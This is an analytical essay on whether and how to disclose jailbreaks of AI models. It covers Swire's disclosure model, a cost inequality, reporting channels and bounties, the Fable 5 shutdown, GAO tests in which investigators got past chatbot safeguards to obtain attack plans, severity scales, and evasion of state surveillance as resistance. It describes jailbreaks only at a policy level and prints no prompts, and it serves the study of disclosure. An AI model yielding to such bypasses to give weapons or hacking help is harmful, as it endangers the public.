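Sharing a jailbreak can change who benefits from a fix. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could locate people from fragments of information, and found that models had become useful to people who want to misuse them for surveillance. Stalkers and secret police both want that help, so fixing a jailbreak that provides it protects people from both, wherever the fix is applied.

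Who benefits from an evasion attack often depends on which systems it defeats. If an altered photograph defeats only police face recognition, protesters get most of the benefit. If it also defeats a bank's identity check, fraudsters benefit too, and the bank's customers have a good claim to a fix that the protesters would not want.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Peter Swire (2004) contrasted the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, thought that each was right in some conditions and built a model to identify those conditions.

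The model has two scales, one for how much disclosure helps attackers and one for how much it helps defenders. The scales have no numbers, only "high" and "low", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes. They give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
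| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep the secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

A private report to the developer is a suitable way to share a jailbreak that would be dangerous to publish but that the developer can fix.

Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work less well for computers than for armies. A hidden trap may stop the first intruder, but it is much less useful against the hundredth if intruders can try often, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Secrecy works better when the defender can change the trap between attempts.

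Flaws in a public chatbot probably won't stay secret for long, because thousands of people can attack it all day, see how it responds and compare notes. A model on an isolated military network gets far fewer hostile attempts, and outsiders see hardly any of the results. Its flaws could stay secret much longer, unless a public model has the same ones.

The security specialist Adam Shostack disputed one of Swire's claims, that supporters of open disclosure assume outsiders already know everything relevant. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he replied that such information circulates in public, restricted and underground markets, and that supporters need to assume only that attackers already know enough. Shostack's version fits jailbreaks better, since criminals may be trading one that neither the developer nor the subjects have heard of.

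Dave Aitel was harsher. Swire had denied that computer security necessarily differs from physical security. Aitel answered that people know whether someone stole their chair today but may not know whether someone hacked them. This matters for the estimates below because an operator that can't tell when someone has used a flaw will have trouble judging how many people know about it.

Applying the model to a state's AI system requires deciding who counts as the defender. For a censorship filter, the defender is the censor. Swire's scales can help predict whether disclosure would make the filter more secure, but they can't be used to judge whether a more secure filter is desirable.

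### A simple inequality

Some rough numbers make it easier to see how rediscovery and patching interact. As an illustration only, suppose that someone holds a secret flaw and is deciding whether to keep it for another year or report it privately. Keeping it is the better choice if

B > (r + l) × H × g

where

- B is the benefit of keeping the flaw for the year,
- r is the chance that a malicious party rediscovers it that year,
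- l is the chance that it leaks,
- H is the harm if a malicious party gets it, in the same units as B,
- g is the share of that harm that a fix would prevent.

The right-hand side is the harm the holder could expect to prevent by reporting. Harm that would happen even after a fix doesn't count against secrecy, which is why g is there. Adding r and l slightly overstates the risk here, because both could happen in the same year.

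Take H as 100 and l as 2%. The table gives the benefit that would justify another year of secrecy.

| | Fix prevents 90% of the harm | Fix prevents 20% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **5.7% chance of rediscovery** | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| **50% chance of rediscovery** | 46.8 | 10.4 |

The 5.7% comes from RAND's software stockpile. The 50% for jailbreaks is a guess, since nobody has measured how often people rediscover them. The benefit of secrecy must exceed 6.9 for a software flaw that a patch would mostly fix, and 10.4 for a jailbreak that is easy to rediscover and hard to fix.

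Faster rediscovery alone would raise the threshold from 6.9 to 46.8, making it much harder to justify keeping the flaw secret. Poorer patching alone would lower it to 1.5, leaving much less reason to report the flaw. Together, the two changes raise the threshold by half, but this result depends heavily on the guesses. If a fix prevented 10% of the harm instead of 20%, the threshold would be 5.2, lower than for the software flaw.

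The case for reporting a jailbreak depends on both how likely others are to rediscover it and how well the developer can fix it. The case is strongest when rediscovery is likely and the fix is good, as may be true of a hosted model whose developer can retrain a filter within days. The argument that secrecy is pointless because jailbreaks are easy to rediscover leaves out one of these factors, as does the argument that reporting is pointless because they are hard to fix.

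### Weapons advice in a commercial model

Suppose a defence ministry buys a commercial model that the public also uses. A ministry scientist finds a jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed advice on chemical weapons, and the ministry considers keeping the jailbreak secret to use in research on protective equipment.

Many people attack the public version, so let r be 50% and l 2%. A new filter would stop some misusers, but others would find another jailbreak or another model, so let g be 50%. With H at 100, the ministry would need a benefit above

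0.52 × 100 × 0.5 = 26

The real benefit is probably far smaller. The ministry has its own scientists, and it could ask the developer for a version that answers their questions, much as the CDC got help with refusals. B should count only what the ministry can't get another way. If that is worth 2, the ministry should report the jailbreak, because secrecy would be better only if the fix prevented less than 4% of the harm.

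An outside researcher who finds the same jailbreak has even less reason to keep it to themselves, apart from the money they might get by selling it. The researcher should tell the developer as well as the ministry, because the ministry can't protect the version the public uses.

An intelligence service that could use the jailbreak to get secrets out of a hostile army's copy of the model might value it more and put B at 30. Because 30 is more than 26, the inequality would then favour secrecy, even though the benefit would go to the service rather than to the people at risk from chemical weapons.

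### A blind spot in a censorship filter

Suppose only one state uses a certain filter to remove political criticism from its social networks. A group abroad finds a kind of post that the filter reliably misses and helps people in the country publish news that way.

Here a malicious party would be something like a fraudster who used the blind spot to spread scams. That is a real harm but a fairly small one, so let H be 5. Let r be 30%, l 10% and g 90%. The threshold is

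0.4 × 5 × 0.9 = 1.8

If the group values a year of uncensored news at 10, in the same units, it should keep the flaw.

r shouldn't include the chance that the censor finds the blind spot on its own, because that would end the benefit rather than cause the harm H. If that chance is 50% each year, the group can expect to have the blind spot for about two years. B grows as more people use the blind spot, but the censor is also likely to notice it sooner.

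The case exposes a defect in the inequality. Suppose the group knows of the blind spot but does nothing with it. B is then zero, and the inequality favours telling the censor in order to prevent some scams. That is an absurd result, because some critical posts may be getting through by accident and a fix would remove them. The inequality treats every fix as harmless. For a state system it needs another term, F, for the yearly harm that the fix itself would do to the subjects:

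B + F > (r + l) × H × g

For weapons advice, F is little more than the nuisance of extra refusals. For censorship it may be the largest number in the sum.

The answer also depends on the flaw affecting only the state's filter. If the state built the filter from an open-weight model that a children's messaging service also uses, the same flaw might let abusers through. With H at 100, the threshold would be 36, and the group would have strong reason to report the flaw. It could try telling only the messaging service, but the censor might still find out. H would also be much larger if the flaw exposed the subjects' own data, as Wallbleed did.

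### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality doesn't account for rights. A defendant who faces prison because of a model's output has a claim to know how the model fails, much as defendants in the Playpen cases argued that they had a claim to know about the FBI's exploit. That claim doesn't get weaker because the flaw is worth 30 to the police and only 26 to everyone else. Some people would say the same about a right not to live under mass surveillance, and would refuse to weigh it against an agency's convenience. Others would weigh it but give the right very great weight.

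Averages can also obscure a small chance of catastrophe. If H is measured in deaths, it is 100 for both a certainty of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths. A government might reasonably be more careful about the second, especially if the harm could destroy a city or spread to other countries.

The inequality also doesn't account for B and H falling on different people. If harm to the public counted one and a half times as much as a gain to the intelligence service, the threshold in the weapons case would rise from 26 to 39, and the service should report the jailbreak after all. That weight can't be calculated, and the holder is badly placed to choose it. An agency knows its own operations well and has an interest in overrating them, while the people at risk usually don't know that the flaw exists.

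## How jailbreaks are reported today, and the Fable 5 case

Someone who decides that a jailbreak should be fixed still has to find somebody who will take the report. They often have no security address to look up and no rough idea of how long to wait before publishing, both of which the finder of a browser bug usually has. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the reporting channels in early August 2026, a finder's options depended on the company and the kind of harm.

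### Where a finder can go

| Channel | Who may report | Who grades the report | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People the company accepts, who must sign a secrecy agreement | The company, by criteria it keeps private | Nothing without the company's consent, with no time limit |
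| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | The findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google's feedback button | Any user | Google, which sends no reply | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | Unclear | No agreed terms |
| FLARE-AI, which passes reports to CERT/CC | Outside researchers | CERT/CC coordinates, but developers choose whether to take part | An advisory after a waiting period, as with software |

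The bounties can pay, and they reach people who can fix the problem. Their secrecy agreements also have a reasonable purpose, since publishing a jailbreak that gets help with nerve agents is dangerous until the developer has blocked it. But the agreements are much broader than that purpose requires. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers every prompt, finding and message. A participant who thinks the company has underrated a flaw can't make that case publicly. Under coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, the researcher could normally publish after a few months.

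Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The programme pays nothing, but it requires no secrecy agreement, and anyone who finds a jailbreak may also report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this channel is so much more open than the one for weapons. Anthropic could reply that weapons advice is more dangerous to publish, which would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret but would hardly justify hiding that a flaw existed and that the company fixed it.

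Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's feedback button offers no place to describe a jailbreak method, and Google warns on its legal complaints form that it may take no action. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

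Looking for jailbreaks can also put a researcher at legal risk. Developers' usage policies forbid seeking harmful output, and a company's promise not to sue good-faith security researchers may not apply if its security programme excludes jailbreaks.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a reporting route that no single developer controls. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released it in July 2026. It sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs to software since 1988. CERT/CC tells the affected makers and later publishes an advisory. For software, it usually publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready, so a maker can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. That deadline would be hard to apply to an unfixed jailbreak that makes a model give weapons advice. FLARE-AI is also at an early stage, and developers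 are free to ignore it.

A developer that receives a jailbreak report usually has no legal duty to pass it on. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone gets hurt would normally fit none of the four.

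### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected security partners. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the case for releasing Fable depended on its safeguards.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested them that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials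 that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

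The legal basis was shaky. The department used a rule that lets it impose an export licence requirement on a single company by confidential letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rule fits, because users receive Fable's answers but not the model itself. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

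Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On June 26 the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. In its letter, the department noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By June 30 Anthropic had a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique, and the department withdrew the remaining controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public regained access to Fable on July 1, after 19 days.

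### How serious the jailbreak was

The day after the shutdown, White House adviser David Sacks set out the government's case, which Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had bypassed the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so Sacks thought the company could hardly dismiss a way to use that weapon as minor.

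Another official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The government was judging the jailbreak by the capabilities the safeguards were holding back. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the flaw or pausing access.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night of the shutdown, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, this turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

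On June 30, after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic gave a fuller account. It added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. The company concluded that the technique had worked only on requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

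Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed inconsistent with the report. A coalition of security experts also argued that less powerful models had the same issue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Anthropic has the better evidence on what the jailbreak released. The government could still reasonably worry about what a skilled attacker might get through the same gap with more time, but a developer can't settle that worry in 90 minutes. The new filter took up to two and a half weeks, so Anthropic could comply that afternoon only by withdrawing the model.

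Severity alone also can't explain why the government treated GPT-5.6 Sol so differently from Fable. A narrow jailbreak had led to Fable's shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in Sol during testing, but Washington still cleared a wider release, and OpenAI launched the model a day later, on July 9. One relevant difference is that OpenAI had first limited Sol to customers the government approved, at the government's request, so officials had time to examine it. When they learned of Amazon's jailbreak, Fable had already been public for two days.

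### What a report to a state can set off

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models, and Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, could call the Treasury secretary. Even so, Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. An independent researcher who reported a jailbreak to an official would have far less influence over the result.

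The report also reached a government that already had other reasons to act. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over limits on military use. According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes played any part. Whether or not he is right, a finder who reports to a state can't assume that officials will consider only the flaw.

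Much of the harm fell on people with no part in the dispute. Security staff, allied governments and companies abroad lost a tool they were using to find and fix flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who report security flaws, complained that the government had published no technical threshold for such an order and that outsiders could see no way to appeal.

For possible victims of hacking, though, the report partly worked. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and might otherwise have been slow to fix it, but under pressure it trained a new filter, opened a channel for outside reports and published a way of grading them.

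Anthropic also promised the US government that it would notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. Someone who reports a jailbreak privately to Anthropic may therefore be reporting it to the government as well. This makes little difference if the jailbreak gets a model to give bomb instructions, but it matters a great deal to someone whose jailbreak also works on an American agency's system, because the agency may hear of it before there is a fix.

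### Two ways of grading a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic were arguing without an agreed measure of severity. Within weeks, Anthropic had drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and CNAS had proposed its own criteria for the government.

| What the graders consider | Anthropic and its partners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | *Capability gain*: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | *Unlocks*: how harmful the content is, and whether people could already get it |
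| Range | *Breadth*: how many hacking tasks or targets it works on | *Universality*: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| Effort to use it | *Ease of weaponization*: how much work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | No separate axis |
| Spread | *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique | *Diffusion*: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
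| Length of task | No separate axis | *Depth*: a single exchange, a conversation, or a long task by an agent |

Anthropic's graders add up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The graders can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic is right that every model it tested could do what Fable did, Amazon's jailbreak would get a 0.

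The scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute, because it measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. CNAS similarly gives a low score to capabilities that are already available. This is a sensible way to decide which flaws to fix first, but it also means that a jailbreak is rated less serious as rival models get worse at refusing, so scores would fall if all developers let their safeguards weaken together.

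The finder's own conduct also affects the score. On Anthropic's scale, a technique gets a 0 for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find and a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, while a public technique gets the highest score. Graders can't account for an intelligence service that has secretly found the same technique, even though that service may be the most dangerous party to have it.

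Neither scale accounts for who operates the model. For example, a jailbreak could make a police chatbot compile files on people who are not under investigation. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, so it would exclude this jailbreak. CNAS's criteria could cover it, but would probably give it a low mark for diffusion because few people can log in to the chatbot, even though those people are police officers who can detain anyone in the files. CNAS's depth axis comes closest to capturing this power, because an agent that can carry out long tasks can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

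Adding the operator as another axis would not be simple, because a single score is useful only if a higher score always means the flaw should be fixed faster. On a censor's filter, the flaws that help the most readers would get the highest scores and be fixed fastest.

### Publishing the result without the method

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, took a middle course between publication and secrecy. In spring 2026, it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each produced a workable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research,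 surveillance and interviews with experts. The models put together existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO named the four products but didn't say which had produced which plan. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO also cut specific results and model details from the public version. GAO issued the report on October 16 and made it public on November 18. The developers could get the findings on request, and all four sent GAO statements for the report saying they had improved their safeguards since the tests. The companies therefore knew before the public, which found out about seven months after the tests.

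The investigators tested each product only once, which is enough to show that all four could fail but far too little to rank them. The public therefore lost less than it might seem when GAO withheld which product went with which plan. A weaker part of the arrangement is that developers apparently had to ask for the findings. Developers can't fix a failure they haven't been told about, and GAO could have sent each company the details as soon as it had tested that company's product.

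Shortly after Fable's launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, published examples of a claimed bypass and what Pliny said were the model's confidential instructions. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Weeks later, in July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld it, citing the political climate. Officials had used a jailbreak as grounds for shutting down a model a month earlier, so the worry is understandable.

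An announcement with no details is less useful than GAO's report. GAO described its tests and had experts check the results, which gives readers some reason to believe it. With a bare announcement, readers can rely only on the finder's reputation, and the developer doesn't know what to fix unless the finder also reports the jailbreak privately. The advantages of withholding details are that nobody can copy the attack and officials have little to act on.

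Keeping a jailbreak secret from the model's developer may also be difficult. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks. Anyone who tests a jailbreak on Fable therefore leaves a copy with the company, which may notice it.

### Proposals for reform

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a replacement for these improvised arrangements. Their paper, summarised by Stanford CRFM, includes a standard flaw report, modelled on software practice, in which the finder would record the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it breaks. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and would let them report anonymously and track the progress of a fix. Developers would also extend their bounties beyond security bugs, which are what most bounties cover, to other kinds of flaws.

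A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass each report to everyone who needs it, first to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and after a delay to the public. The center is meant to reach those whom direct reporting can miss. Companies don't always say when they build a model into a product, so the finder can't list everyone affected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes straight away. They say secrecy agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but finders should be free to describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Each developer should publish its grading criteria, ideally let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year. Developers should also share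 data on jailbreaks and the defences that work against them.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, check who the finders are, grade the flaws and notify all affected developers at once. It would pay finders from a fund the developers pay into, and publish how many jailbreaks each model has had and how long the fixes took. Publishing this would be especially valuable because outsiders now mostly have to take a developer's word for how quickly it fixes things.

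The two plans agree on most points but differ over anonymity. Longpre and colleagues would let people report to a developer anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would verify everyone who submits. Verification makes sense for someone claiming to have a recipe for a nerve agent, but it would deter an official who has found a jailbreak in their own ministry's system, or a researcher who lives under the government that runs the system.

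Both plans also send reports to government agencies before any public disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse notify agencies at the same time as developers, while the jailbreak still works. Neither plan has a rule about what an agency may do with a jailbreak during that period. This omission matters little for a commercial chatbot, but when an army or police force runs the model, the agency that receives the report may be the operator, or may want to use the jailbreak against someone else's model.

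### When the recipient also uses the models

The US government has built something similar for software flaws. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse set up under President Trump's June 2026 order, is meant to check flaws that AI systems find and to coordinate the distribution of patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. The Treasury, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA all helped set up Gold Eagle, according to a late-June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The NSA, whose work includes breaking into computers, therefore helped design the body to which companies are to send unfixed flaws. Gold Eagle doesn't handle jailbreaks, but it is the best available evidence of how this government would design a body to receive reports of them.

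The NSA also reportedly examines models before the public can use them. Developers can voluntarily give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. *Policy Pulse* reports that the government moved the assessment of such models into a classified process run by the NSA and CISA. It also reports that the government told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had completed more than 40 evaluations, to stop publishing its findings. The UK AI Security Institute still publishes its own findings. Anthropic has also promised the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, so government testers can look for jailbreaks before outside finders can.

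CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA take in each jailbreak report, reproduce the attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models and decide when the public may be told. The NSA would then have a tested collection of attacks and a list of the models each one works on, which is more or less a stockpile. The VEP doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks, so no existing rule plainly obliges the agency to disclose them.

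There is still a good argument for involving the government. The Fable shutdown went badly partly because nobody in government had an established way to check Amazon's report. A team that tried the same requests on other models, as Anthropic later did, could have found within a day or two that weaker models did the same thing. The NSA has people who can run such tests, and it may know which hostile groups are looking for such a jailbreak. It also has an interest in getting jailbreaks fixed, because American agencies run many of the same models as everyone else. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has kept a reported jailbreak for its own use.

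But the arrangement can do harm without anyone acting in bad faith. An agency using a jailbreak against a foreign army has a reason to grade it as minor or ask for a longer delay before publication. Outsiders couldn't tell such a request from a sincere one, since the grading would be classified. The developer would find it hard to object if it needed the same government's approval for its next release.

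The obvious remedy is to separate the people who receive reports from the people who might use them. A civilian body could take in jailbreaks, pass them to the developers immediately, and give intelligence agencies only a description until there is a fix. CERT/CC is the most natural candidate in the United States, although it is part of a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department. GAO answers to Congress and has no intelligence or military operations to support, but it investigates particular questions and doesn't run a reporting line.

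Separation within one government also does little to help a finder who is worried about that government's own use of a model. A researcher in Germany who jailbreaks an American model used by the German police could report it to the developer, which may tell the US government, or to a German agency, which may tell the police. The researcher can ask either one to keep the report confidential but cannot force it to.

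## Attacks on state systems as resistance, and the Wallbleed case

The people who run channels for reporting flaws mostly assume that fixing a flaw is an improvement. Some scholars and security researchers reject that assumption for systems that states use on their own people, and regard certain attacks on those systems as legitimate resistance. Their examples mostly come from face recognition and internet censorship, which governments have used on the public for much longer than they have used chatbots.

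### Whom a more secure system shuts out

In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a challenge to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that DARPA never said who the technology should be safe from or who might deceive it.

Employers, landlords and police usually deploy face recognition on people with less power, who rarely get a say. Even opting out can be intrusive. In early 2020, anyone who wanted to be left out of Clearview AI, a face-search tool built from online pictures, had to send the company an image of their government ID. Albert and colleagues also borrow from the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how states replace complicated local customs about names and land with standard records that officials can read. Face recognition makes the people in a crowd readable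 to officials in much the same way.

For people in that position, what engineers call attacks may be the only way to resist. Since the software can't distinguish protesters from robbers, an engineer who makes it better at catching robbers also makes it better at catching protesters. Hardening a system (making it more resistant to attack) therefore has political effects even if the engineer only meant to fix a bug.

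This is a good argument against assuming that every fix is an improvement, but leaving the flaw open isn't necessarily better, because the robber benefits from that too. The better choice depends on who would use the flaw and what the state does to the people it identifies. If two police forces ran identical software, one to look for a kidnapper and the other to arrest everyone at a demonstration, the case for a fix would be much stronger for the first.

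### The four-step arms race

Albert and colleagues also argue that hardening can lead to more invasive surveillance. They describe a contest between a state and peaceful protesters:

1. The state uses face recognition to suppress a protest, and the protesters cover their faces with masks.
2. The state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse it.
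3. The state hardens its software with a toolkit that the Chinese company Baidu has released to the public. The protesters try specially made glasses.
4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The protesters end up worse off than when they started, because a walk is harder to disguise than a face. Albert and colleagues concede that the scenario may seem far-fetched, but offer it as a warning to engineers who publish defences without asking who will use them.

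But the scenario is just as much a warning to protesters, because the state makes each of its later moves in response to a successful evasion. An evasion that few people know about would probably work for longer and provoke less of a response. It is also unclear how much of the escalation the evasions cause. A government that wants to identify protesters may buy software that recognises people by their walk as soon as it is cheap enough, even if nobody has worn a mask.

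Albert and colleagues want the companies that sell these systems to break the cycle. Vendors would refuse customers with poor human rights records, and would not help any customer harden a system where rights are at risk, for example by making an authoritarian government's cameras harder for protesters to avoid. They would also build in features to log how customers use the system and disable it if customers misuse it.

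This proposal is based on ones for the spyware industry, where Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary rules have done little to stop determined governments. Their third step exposes another weakness, since a state that can download a free toolkit doesn't need its vendor's help. A vendor that refuses may also face serious consequences. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over two limits on use, and refusing to repair a system that officials depend on would presumably anger them more. The proposal is most likely to work where the state can't easily replace the vendor or do the repair itself.

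### What researchers said about their own work

If engineers treat security as good in itself, few of them will think of building tools for protesters. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked for this attitude in papers from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. That year the organisers required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, both good and bad.

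The researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust" and "attack". They found 154 matches and kept the 91 that dealt with attacks on models or defences against such attacks. At least two of the four researchers read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 91 papers, 88 had an impact statement.

| Assumption in the statement | Made it | Did not | Could not be judged |
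|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is a goal in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The first result is fairly strong. About 70% of the statements treated robustness as an end in itself, or 85% of those the researchers could classify. The second is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, most researchers in the field make both assumptions, but only 38 of the 88 statements (43%) reflected the second. That share rises to 83% only after excluding the 42 statements that gave no clear view.

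The researchers warn that the results matter only if the statements reflect what authors really value. The statements may not, because authors wrote them to satisfy a new rule, and 58 of the 88 mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. The title search probably biased the sample, since people who put "robust" in a title tend to think robustness is good, while a paper about hiding from cameras might contain none of the search terms. The study also left out attacks that reveal whether someone's data was used in training, which are among the uses the 2020 paper defended.

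The sorting also required judgement, and the people who did it had already argued that attacks can be socially useful. So the study is decent evidence that authors at one conference rarely publicly questioned the value of security, but it can't establish what they believed or what people who work on chatbots believe now.

### Tools for citizens

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Barez, Friend and colleagues asked the field to shift its priorities toward protecting privacy, producing explanations of AI decisions that a court could check, and building tools that people can use against surveillance. These tools might scramble faces on a phone in real time or disguise someone's internet traffic. Their examples of surveillance come from democracies as well as China, and include the London police's use of live face recognition at protests.

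They acknowledge several drawbacks. The tools make individuals responsible for a problem that institutions created, and people who are already disadvantaged may find them hardest to use. App stores and other platforms could ban the tools as malware. A tool can also stop working when the state updates its model, and the resulting arms race may make heavier surveillance seem normal.

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that the race is futile because the state, with corporate help, will always win. They reply that even a partial loss of accuracy can make repression more expensive or give a court reason to doubt the evidence. They cite Tor and PGP, a program for encrypting email, as inexpensive tools that shifted power towards citizens.

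A face-scrambling tool is more like Tor than PGP. It usually works by exploiting a mistake that particular software makes, and a state that has the tool can train the software not to make that mistake. Tor is in a similar position, because censors keep trying to block it and its developers keep finding ways around them, whereas PGP protects messages even though every government can read its code.

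The claim that resistance makes censorship harder to run has better support. In September 2025 somebody leaked more than 100,000 files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship systems to governments. Antipov (2026) reports in *Слив исходников, 500 репозиториев и баг с DNS* that in Ethiopia a rule against Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, also affected TikTok, the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times*. Geedge's developers had to add popular sites to a list of exceptions. Psiphon had forced the censors to choose between blocking too much and doing extra work, though it had not defeated them.

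How much a partial loss of accuracy helps one person depends on how often the state gets to try. Suppose a tool cuts a camera's chance of recognising a protester from 90% to 40%. If she walks past five cameras and their results are independent, the chance that at least one recognises her is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

She has gained very little. Cameras that run the same software tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower. But relying on a tool that works most of the time can still be dangerous.

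The argument about courts has a different limit. A defendant can use the software's failures only if the court knows about them, so someone has to publish that the software fails, but not necessarily how it fails.

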